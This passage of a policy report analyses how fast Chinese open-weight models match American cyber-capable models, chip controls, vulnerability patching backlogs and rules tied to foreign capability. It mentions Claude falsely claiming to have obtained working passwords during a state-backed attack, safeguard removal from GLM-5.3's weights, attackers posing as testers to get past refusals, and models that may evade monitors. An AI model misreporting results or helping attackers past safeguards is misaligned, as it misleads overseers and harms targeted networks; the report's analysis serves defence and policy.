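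The released Chinese models do not look like stolen copies either. A lab with Mythos Preview's weights could have published a model that wrote exploits as well as Mythos Preview, and none has. An intelligence agency would keep a stolen model secret, so no benchmark would reveal it. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese officials privately feared an American model they could not get. If so, those officials at least did not know of a stolen copy, which is weak evidence against such a theft.

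### Chips and computing power

American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China. CNAS lists three ways around them: smuggling chips, using foreign computers remotely and making chips in China. The Decoder reported that Kratsios has accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. Kratsios has not said publicly how many chips Moonshot had or how it got them. The number matters because a few hundred would add little to a large training run.

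The controls have left a wide gap in computing capacity. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, and it doesn't show how much computing power any lab can devote to one model.

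The gap may matter less than it seems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more to the growth in capabilities in recent years than additional computing power has. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

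A lab could complete a training run of that size with far less computing power than Colossus 2 has. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the lab gets 40% of that in practice, 25,000 chips would complete 10^26 operations in about 116 days. The lab would need more chips for failed runs, experiments and serving customers, but still fewer than Colossus 2 has.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the computing advantage R that makes up for a lag of L months is:

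R = 6^(L/12)

If American labs had 14 times as much computing power for each model and nothing else differed, the lag would be about 18 months. The actual lag of four to seven months corresponds to an advantage of only 1.8 to 2.8 times, so either the gap in computing power between labs is smaller than the gap between those two sites, or Chinese labs make up for it through efficiency, copied answers and American chips. This calculation is rough because it applies a general rate of progress to cyber tasks and assumes that new methods reach everyone at once.

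Chip controls alone are unlikely to keep Chinese labs years behind. A lab that learns a better method needs fewer chips for the same result, and methods spread through papers, released models and people who change jobs. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, but it still built GLM-5.3.

Controls can still slow Chinese labs. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding a better method takes many experiments. A shortage would therefore hold back a lab trying to overtake its rivals more than one trying to follow them. But followers need computing power too. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by using more of it on an existing model, and tighter controls might have delayed that model by weeks or months.

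Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, further weakens chip controls. CNAS points out that when a Chinese lab has Claude write its training examples, the computing happens in an American data center, which frees the lab's own chips for other uses. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because a lab needs advanced chips to use the copied data at scale. Both points can be true, which suggests that chip controls and account checks would work better together than either would alone.

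### Limits that Chinese labs set themselves

Z.ai offered tiered access when it announced GLM-5.3 in August, but the tiers stopped mattering once it published the weights about two weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, cutting the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400.

The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit its hacking ability. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the improvement. AISI then found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on two networks with basic defenses and did not refuse any requests.

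The removal may have done so little because breaking into a network relies heavily on ordinary computer skills. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete practical jobs by typing commands, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that good at administering computers has learned much of what an intruder needs without studying attacks. AISI had no unfiltered version to compare, so the model might still have done better on AISI's ranges without the removal. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power could try to train the model on the missing material.

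Keeping the weights private would be more effective. Alibaba did so with Qwen4-Max in mid-November while claiming the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Its reasons may have been commercial, since a company that sells access earns more if customers cannot run the model themselves.

Beijing has considered limits of its own. In July, officials discussed with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance whether to restrict access to China's most advanced models, according to Reuters' sources, cited in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). The sources said officials also considered using national security law against anyone who leaks or steals AI technology. Chinese labs later published the weights of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the talks had not produced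 a general ban by November. Alibaba's decision came four months after the reported meetings, but no published source connects the two.

### Whether open release will continue

China has strong reasons to keep publishing models. *Two Loops* (2026), from USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes a cycle in which free models attract users, usage helps developers improve the models, and better models attract more users. The House committees cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year.

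American companies have become substantial users of Chinese models. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on customized Qwen models, handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and Anysphere built the main model in Cursor, its programming tool, on a Moonshot model. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take up to six months. These companies get cheap models they can adapt, while China gains influence over a market that American labs might otherwise dominate.

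But the influence labs gain by publishing their models doesn't pay for training. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny, and the House committees wrote that leading Chinese labs are running heavy losses with state support. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A lab under financial pressure could keep its best model closed and publish an older or smaller one, which would preserve much of its influence and bring in more revenue.

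American restrictions lose much of their effect if even one leading Chinese lab keeps publishing its models. If four labs each had a 50% chance of publishing their next flagship model and decided independently, the chance that at least one would publish would be about 94%. Alibaba's choice to keep Qwen4-Max closed therefore makes little difference as long as Moonshot and Z.ai publish theirs. An order from Beijing against publishing would have more effect because it would bind all the labs at once.

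Chinese labs will probably keep releasing open-weight models through 2027, but with longer delays before they publish the weights and more of their best models kept closed. This forecast is most likely to fail if a Chinese model becomes so good at attacking Chinese networks that Beijing worries more about those attacks than about the influence it would lose by ending open releases. If Beijing did end them, criminals and small defenders abroad would wait longer for new capabilities, while Chinese intelligence agencies could still use the unreleased models.

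## What defenders can do before capabilities spread

If Chinese labs keep publishing strong models, the value of an American restriction depends largely on what defenders fix while it lasts. So far they have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. By early November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Companies have fixed flaws in their own code considerably faster.

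### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

After a model flags a suspected flaw, someone has to check that it is real and report it to the software's maintainer. The maintainer then has to write and release a patch, and users have to install it.

Searching is already cheap. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, examined a search in which Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the model cost no more than about $417 to $833 per finding. That figure leaves out all the human work. They propose counting the cost of each flaw that a maintainer accepts:

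cost per accepted flaw = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T)/(N × π)

Here C_G is the cost of generating reports, C_V is the cost of checking them, C_R is the cost of preparing a tested fix, and C_T is the cost of the maintainer's review and release. N is the number of reports, and π is the share that are genuine. A better model mainly lowers C_G, but it can raise the cost per accepted flaw if it produces many more weak reports for people to check.

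In an earlier project, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports on Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assumed that an expert costing $100 to $250 an hour would spend half an hour to two hours checking each report. Checking would cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, possibly more than the search. Mozilla didn't publish its real costs, so the estimate shows only that checking can easily become the larger expense.

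Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the open-source flaws its models find, and the first long backlog is in checking them. On 2 November the dashboard listed 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that a shortage of people limited reviews to about 6,000 over six months. At that rate of about 1,000 a month, reviewers would need more than two and a half years to check the remaining 31,590, even if Claude found nothing more.

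Reporting confirmed flaws to maintainers adds another delay. The firms had confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of these. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and a lack of capacity held back many others. During the delay, someone else may find the same flaw. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an outside check, so maintainers got them sooner but had to check them themselves.

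Flaws next wait for maintainers to patch them. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will wait. The table combines the dashboard's November figures with its 22 May figures, which were recorded in a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

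| Open-source flaws found with Claude | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100. The number of unpatched reports tripled even though the share patched doubled. According to its *About this dashboard*, Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals, so maintainers received more reports than the table shows. Some of the unchecked reports are probably wrong and need no patch, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

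A patch protects users only if they install it before attackers exploit the flaw. By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first, so that users have time to update. But when attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw, they now do so within 20 hours on average, according to the IAPS figure given earlier, and a hospital that updates once a month is far too slow. Anthropic attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Maintainers have released the 629 patches on the dashboard, but nobody has published how many users installed them.

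### Partner results and the dispute over them

Glasswing's corporate partners have reported much larger numbers. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Microsoft expects its patch counts to keep growing for some time. These patches improve the vendors' code, but they also create extra work for customers, who have to test and install them all.

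The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own open-source scanning had added 5,500, and raters had so far judged more than 33,000 of the combined total to be serious. The partner figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if the partners who found the most flaws were the most likely to answer. The partner figure also doesn't show how many of the verified flaws were repaired.

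Companies seem to repair their own code quickly. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Companies have paid engineers who know the code, and they don't have to report flaws to a stranger and wait for an answer. Mozilla makes open-source software but has a large professional staff. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla had built the search on its existing systems for testing, removing duplicates, tracking bugs and releasing updates.

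Outsiders have questioned the open-source figures. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results a failure. It counted only 217 fixes by November, 15 more than in September.

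VulnCheck took its count from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, which has never matched the dashboard. In September, Garrity found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. The dashboard count had risen by 208 by November, or roughly 100 a month, so repair had probably not stalled as VulnCheck suggested. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the ledger omits most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. Even by the dashboard's higher count, seven in eight reported flaws remained unpatched.

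VulnCheck's evidence on quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool used by a very large number of programs, received 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. The service sends reports that no human has reviewed, and people have searched curl's code unusually thoroughly, so the result doesn't disprove the 94.2% confirmation rate that outside firms found elsewhere. But it does mean that rate isn't a reliable guide to unreviewed reports.

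Severity ratings also need a human check. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly every flaw is marked urgent, a maintainer with time to fix only ten this month can't tell which ten matter most.

### A vendor with more flaws than it can fix

Suppose a vendor receives 100 confirmed flaws a month and can fix 60. The queue after t months is:

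unpatched flaws = starting queue + (100 − 60) × t

If the queue starts empty, the vendor will have received reports of 450 flaws after 4.5 months, roughly the time between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It will have fixed 270 of them, leaving 180. If customers take a month to install patches, the last 60 won't be in place when the open-weight model arrives, so customers will be exposed to 240 of the 450 flaws.

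| Vendor and customers | Not yet patched | Patched but not installed | Total still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 fixes a month, one month to install | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| 60 fixes a month, one week to install | 180 | 14 | 194 |
| 80 fixes a month, one month to install | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| 80 fixes a month, one week to install | 90 | 18 | 108 |

In this example, fixing a third more flaws each month helps more than installing patches four times as fast, because most of the exposed flaws have no patch. Faster installation would help more if the vendor kept up with its reports. An extra month of restriction would raise the vendor's total of exposed flaws, since it would receive reports of 100 more and fix only 60. This isn't an argument against the extra month, because the flaws exist whether or not anyone has reported them.

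The order in which a vendor fixes flaws matters as much as its speed. Suppose 30 of each month's 100 flaws are serious. If the vendor fixes them in order of arrival, 72 serious flaws are still exposed after 4.5 months, including those with patches that customers have not installed. If it fixes the serious ones first, only the 30 from the last month are still exposed. The vendor gets this benefit without working any faster, but only if it can tell which flaws are serious.

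The example treats all flaws as equally easy for an attacker to find, but real attackers would find only some of them. It also assumes a constant supply of reports. If reports stopped after 4.5 months, the vendor would clear its queue in another three months.

### Measures that take days or weeks

An organization that only uses software cannot make its vendor fix flaws faster, but it can install the patches the vendor has released, starting with machines reachable from the internet. It does not need to treat every flaw as an emergency. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's finding that, by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws published that year. Known exploitation and exposure to the internet are therefore better guides to what to patch immediately than a severity score alone.

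Patching also has a limit. Almost 29% of the flaws that VulnCheck first saw attackers exploit in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published, so no customer could have learned of them from the public record in time. Anthropic therefore recommends controls that work whether or not a particular patch arrives, such as safer default settings, a login step beyond the password, and detailed network logs. It acknowledges that this advice isn't new.

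AISI's December tests give some idea of how much such controls help against a downloadable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the range with basic defenses, 1 of 10 on the harder version and none of 12 on the well-secured one. Good basic security seems to make a large difference, but AISI changed several things at once between ranges, so the effect of each control can't be separated.

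A success rate of 1 in 10 is still uncomfortable if the attacker can simply try again. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 41% at that rate and 83% at 3 in 10. What changes this is a defender who notices. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker locked out with probability d, the chance that a persistent attacker ever succeeds is:

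p/(p + (1 − p)d)

If failed attempts are never detected (d = 0), the attacker eventually gets in. If half of failures lead to a lockout (d = 0.5), the attacker's chance of getting in falls to 46% when each attempt has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3), and to 18% when p is 0.1. Prevention and monitoring therefore strengthen each other. The value of d is a guess because AISI's ranges had no active defenders. A model that tries to avoid notice may also be harder to catch than one with no reason to hide.

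GPT-6 Astra broke into the well-secured range in every completed run, so a network with no known route in is not safe from every model. But such a network is safer from the models criminals can download today, which is reason enough for an organization that hasn't turned on a second login step to do so this week.

### Measures that take months

Giving more defenders access to strong models takes longer, because someone has to vet users or build a product that limits what they can do. Anthropic took the second route in August. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that lets business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code. Customers don't talk to the model, so they can't ask it for an exploit. They get a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and a person has to approve each fix.

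This could reach many small operators if their security suppliers build the model into tools the operators already use, which Anthropic has begun arranging. It avoids much of the trade-off between gated and open access. But a product that returns only patches is little help to a defender who needs to ask an unexpected question during an attack, as Hugging Face's team did in July.

The three access tiers that Anthropic opened to security professionals in October address that need. Opus 5.5 refused all 50 attack tasks in a test when the requests came from an ordinary user. In the lowest tier, meant for defensive work such as investigating incidents, its safeguards still blocked 46. In the middle tier, for people with permission to attack their own or a client's systems, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. At that level, nearly all the protection comes from checking who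 the applicant is, so an attacker who deceives Anthropic gets the same model as an approved tester.

Anthropic offers free scans to open-source maintainers. Its *OSS Scanner* describes the service as a fast track for established projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws. That condition is sensible, since a project with a backlog gains nothing from more reports, but it excludes the overwhelmed volunteers who most need help.

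Anthropic also created a $35 million fund for organizations that help secure open-source software. The fund pays in credits for using Claude, but the scarcest resource is the time of people who know the code. The fund therefore only partly addresses patching, the real bottleneck that TNW (2026) said it targets. Anthropic had earlier given open-source security groups $4 million in cash, which can pay for those people's time directly. Credits can still save maintainers some work if someone else uses them to reproduce a flaw, write a fix and test it before sending them anything.

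Pesoli and colleagues propose that a company that depends on an open-source component should normally pay for finding flaws, checking them and drafting fixes, then give the maintainer a complete package that explains what each fix changes. They suggest judging such programs by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Anthropic said in June that it planned to move its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing them and to fixing and deploying patches. By November, the dashboard didn't yet show much of a shift.

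AI can write many of the patches, but a maintainer still has to read them. The Hacker News reported that the companies 1Password and Veracode had both shown that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems. A bad patch in a component that thousands of products share could do more damage than the flaw it was meant to fix, so maintainers have good reason not to accept patches as fast as a model can write them.

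### Replacing old systems

Some flaws can't be patched because the manufacturer no longer issues patches, or because the owner can't stop the machine long enough to install one. For example, a water utility with decades-old control equipment would need years to budget for and install a replacement, far longer than any measured release lag. But it can separate the equipment from the internet within weeks, and this may be the most useful thing it can do before the next open-weight model comes out.

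Vendors can also redesign software so that a whole class of flaw stops being useful. In the logs of Mozilla's AI search for flaws in Firefox, engineers saw the model repeatedly try to escape the browser's protections by tampering with certain shared internal objects. The attempts failed because Mozilla had earlier changed the browser to lock those objects by default. That change blocked attacks nobody had thought of yet, so Mozilla did not have to patch each one.

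Pesoli and colleagues argue that this kind of cleanup is an underrated use of AI for defense. The owner of a codebase has its tests, its build system and the authority to change it, while an attacker has none of these. A redesign also remains useful after attackers get a better model, whereas patching individual flaws has to start again with every model release.

### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

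Anthropic (2026) disclosed a problem in this slow category in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in faulty code that a programmer can correct, everyone who uses an affected method has to switch to another, and both ends of a connection have to support the same one.

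NIST has already published post-quantum standards that can replace the old methods. They are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics that does not share these weaknesses. Defenders were therefore much better placed than if the models had found a problem in the newest methods, because they could begin replacing the old ones without knowing what was wrong with them.

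The companies told the US government first and worked with it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to move faster to the new post-quantum encryption standards. It warned that delay would expose sensitive information and raise costs (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no immediate threat. Otto concluded that an organization's readiness now depends on how easily it can switch encryption methods, rather than on its faith in any one of them.

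Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, and to switch the most critical ones before that. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which both labs signed along with Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, supports moving "as soon as possible" but sets no common deadline. Small organizations will mostly depend on these suppliers to make the change for them, but they will also have to be willing to replace equipment that can't support it.

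The companies did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Withholding the methods is easy to justify because publishing them would immediately help attackers, and defenders can switch without them. But outsiders cannot judge how long the head start might be. If a Chinese lab could repeat the work four to seven months after the announcement, the lag AISI usually finds for released models, it would do so between early April and early July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI might finish switching just in time, but most of the internet would not.

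That calculation is very rough. The lag for a mathematical discovery could be longer, because a rival has to find the right idea as well as build a capable model, or shorter, because other labs now know there is something to find. If the weaknesses turn out to allow decryption, an adversary who has been recording encrypted traffic could read it later, even if the sender has since switched to different encryption.

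Even so, this is the best case for withholding. It protects a specific piece of knowledge that no released model is known to supply, for a limited time, while defenders carry out a repair they already know how to make. Gated access to a general-purpose model rarely meets all those conditions.

### Attacks seen so far

The number of published software flaws has risen sharply. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in CVE, the main public catalog of vulnerabilities, between January and early November. To exclude unreliable submissions, Epoch AI looked only at flaws reported by 21 major organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, and still found a spike. It thinks the spike is almost certainly due in part to flaws becoming easier to find. The Record, a security news site, reported in September that attacks had not risen to match.

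Later data support this. VulnCheck has linked 442 entries in the catalog to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them, one in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and one in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program. In late September the count was 2 of 300, so the number known to be exploited did not rise as VulnCheck linked 142 more. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

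The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. At the usual rate of about 1%, attackers would have exploited four or five of the 442 flaws, and the difference between that and the two they did exploit could easily be chance. Anthropic also reported the flaws privately so that maintainers could fix them before attackers learned of them, and if that worked, few would be exploited. And VulnCheck's list wouldn't include a flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret.

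In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The attackers pretended to be doing legitimate security testing. Claude did most of the work, although it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The intrusions into Mexican government organizations in early 2026 followed a similar pattern. In both cases, AI mostly saved labor on familiar methods.

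Confirmed attacks with open-weight models are rarer and simpler. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent requests to one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, which wrote the commands for collecting files from infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. The case shows that state hackers will use a Chinese open-weight model, but they may not have needed one, since any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance. The best-documented use of such a model in a major incident in 2026 was by a defender, Hugging Face.

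Anthropic monitors Claude, so investigators are much more likely to learn about its misuse than about misuse of a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a private machine. After an attack using a private copy, the victim finds a stolen password or a working exploit, but usually no sign that AI was involved. If attackers switched from closed models to open ones, criminal use of AI would therefore appear to fall in the public record.

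Total attack numbers can also hide changes in how attackers get in. According to figures Pesoli and colleagues collected, 20% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 report and 33% of the cases Mandiant investigated began with an exploited vulnerability. If AI increased those intrusions by a quarter and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by only 5% to 8%, which is easy to miss. Attackers might also switch from stolen passwords to exploits without attacking more often. Many will not bother with exploits as long as stolen passwords are easier to use, however good the available models become.

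Attacks by the most skilled groups are the hardest to count because intelligence services choose targets that rarely disclose attacks, and some of their intrusions go unnoticed for years. The strongest open-weight models are also very new. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August and Kimi K3.1 Pro's in early November, so data that stop in November cover about ten weeks of GLM-5.3's availability and a few days of Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

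The lack of a rise in attacks counts against the prediction that easier discovery of flaws would quickly set off a wave of attacks too large to overlook. It is much weaker evidence against a slower increase, or one confined to well-chosen targets. European data may help clarify this in 2027. The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September, as TNW noted, and they require manufacturers to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products.

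## Rules that would adjust to foreign capability

Neither Anthropic's gated access nor the June order came with a public plan for when a Chinese lab published an equivalent model. A rule could address this in advance by expiring on a fixed date, loosening when a foreign model passes a test, covering only the newest models, or depending on China accepting the same limit.

### A window that expires

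A fixed window is the easiest rule to run. A lab or an agency sets the length in advance, so nobody has to measure anything, and defenders know how long they have. The 30-day testing period in the executive order works this way.

Choosing the length of the window is harder, because nobody knows when an open-weight equivalent will appear. If the window is too long, its last weeks achieve little, and if it is too short, the lab opens access before an equivalent exists. AISI's range of four to seven months is only a rough guide.

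A window also treats all of a model's abilities alike. A six-month window starting with the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June would have ended on 9 December. By then Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on two networks with basic defenses, but no published test had shown a Chinese model writing exploits as well as Mythos 5. A lab that lifted all its limits that day would have given attackers a model that wrote exploits better than any they could download.

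Labs can manipulate when a time-based restriction ends. A company that wants to sell sooner can start the waiting period early by announcing a model before it is ready, and one that wants to keep a model scarce can restart the period by calling a small update a new model. Foreign labs have little opportunity to manipulate the timing, since nothing they do changes the end date.

### A trigger based on tests

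A trigger loosens the limits on a named task once a foreign model matches the American one at it. AISI and CAISI are the obvious testers. In 2026 they published results one week after Kimi K3 was released, about five weeks after GLM-5.3 was announced, and just over six weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro was announced. A trigger could therefore work within weeks of a release, which is fairly quick compared with a lag of several months. However, AISI also planned tests of Kimi K3 whose results had not appeared three months later, so the rule would need a deadline for results and a default if nobody met it.

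The choice of test matters a great deal. A threshold based on CyberGym would have been met in August, when GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Fable 5, even though GLM-5.3 was far behind on ExploitBench.

A trigger can also go off by mistake when samples are small. Suppose an American model finishes a cyber range half the time and a Chinese model a quarter of the time. With 10 attempts each, the Chinese model would have about a 17% chance of equaling or beating the American one. With 40 attempts each, that chance falls to about 1%. AISI used 10 attempts on the two ranges that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished, which is enough for a useful report but rather few for a legal rule.

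Both Chinese and American labs would have reasons to influence the result. A Chinese lab could loosen American limits by training its model for the named test, even if the model gave attackers little real ability. It could also make its model score low on purpose if it profited from American restrictions. An American lab would have less reason to stop a rival from distilling its model's answers if a stronger rival would free the lab to sell its best model.

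A trigger handles parity on one task better than a fixed window does, because it loosens restrictions on that task alone. A lab can't release one skill by itself, so it would have to adjust its classifiers, for instance to allow ordinary network testing while still blocking browser exploits. That would work only if the classifiers could tell the two apart. Mistakes would do less damage if the trigger only widened access to a closed model, because the lab could reverse that but couldn't take back published weights.

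Even a rule that correctly detects gains in foreign capability may loosen restrictions too much. In Commey's model, if enough opportunists would misuse an easily available AI model, closed access can remain the better choice no matter how quickly skilled adversaries find substitutes.

### Limits on only the newest models

A rolling limit restricts a lab's newest model until the lab releases a successor. It requires no tests of foreign models, takes effect immediately, and leaves most users no more than one generation behind.

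The problem with a rolling limit is that American release schedules would determine how long a restriction lasts. It would have lifted the restriction on Mythos Preview after nine weeks, when Mythos 5 came out. That was more than four months before a downloadable model matched Mythos Preview at breaking into defended networks. The faster American labs improved their models, the less time defenders would get. A lab could also end the restriction on a model whenever it liked by releasing a slightly better one.

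A better version would restrict any model that is far enough ahead of the best open-weight model. On Epoch AI's cyber index in October, Mythos Preview was five points ahead of GLM-5.3, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were 11 points ahead. A rule covering models more than five points ahead would restrict the full abilities of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra but not those of Mythos Preview. The threshold would rise as open-weight models improved.

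This version needs someone to keep the index current, and an error of one point would put Mythos Preview on the other side of the threshold. A combined score also doesn't show which tasks have reached parity. If Chinese models improved sharply at network intrusion, their overall scores could rise enough to lift the restrictions on an American model whose exploit writing they still couldn't match.

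### Limits that China matches

Restrictions on US labs would last longer if Chinese labs observed them too, under an agreement between the two countries. The simplest agreement would bar labs in both countries from publishing the weights of models that can do specified tasks. An exception would cover tasks that published models from both countries can already do, so parity on one task would not end the agreement on others.

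An agreement on publishing weights would be easier to verify than one on training, because anyone can see when weights appear online, while what a lab trains or uses privately is much harder to see. Testing before release would be slow unless each government accepted the other's results. A lab could cheat by publishing through an affiliate in a third country, or by releasing a model just below the capability limit with instructions for training it further. A breach could not be undone, so the threat of ending the agreement would have to deter it.

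The bargain is also uneven, because Chinese labs gain influence by publishing weights, while the leading American labs mostly sell access to closed models and would give up little. Washington would probably have to offer something in return. If it offered easier access to chips, it would give up one of its main ways of slowing Chinese labs.

Existing talks are far from such an agreement. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers each government's own forces and does not limit what companies may release.

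On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The G20 includes both the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which limits release. Disclosure and independent checks would still help supply the measurements that a matched limit needs, and they may be easier to agree on first.

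### Rival clauses in the labs' own policies

The leading American labs already have rules that refer to their competitors. These rules are in voluntary safety frameworks, in which each company describes the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous.

OpenAI's clause comes closest to a trigger. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective.

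Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's tasks, arguably meets the first condition for network intrusion. The last condition is weak in this case, because OpenAI could easily be more protective than a rival with almost no working safeguards. The requirement not to raise overall risk is stronger, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had been met. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects safety recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

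So far OpenAI has tightened its restrictions instead. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published four days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, described a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training and a hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI had found early evidence that its Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyber capability. It also added monitoring that takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. GPT-6 Astra was still available by late October. The slowdown concerned the danger of OpenAI's own agents during training, which a rival's release does not reduce.

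In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures, but only if every competitor with such a model can show strong ones, so a single competitor that can't would release Anthropic from this second commitment.

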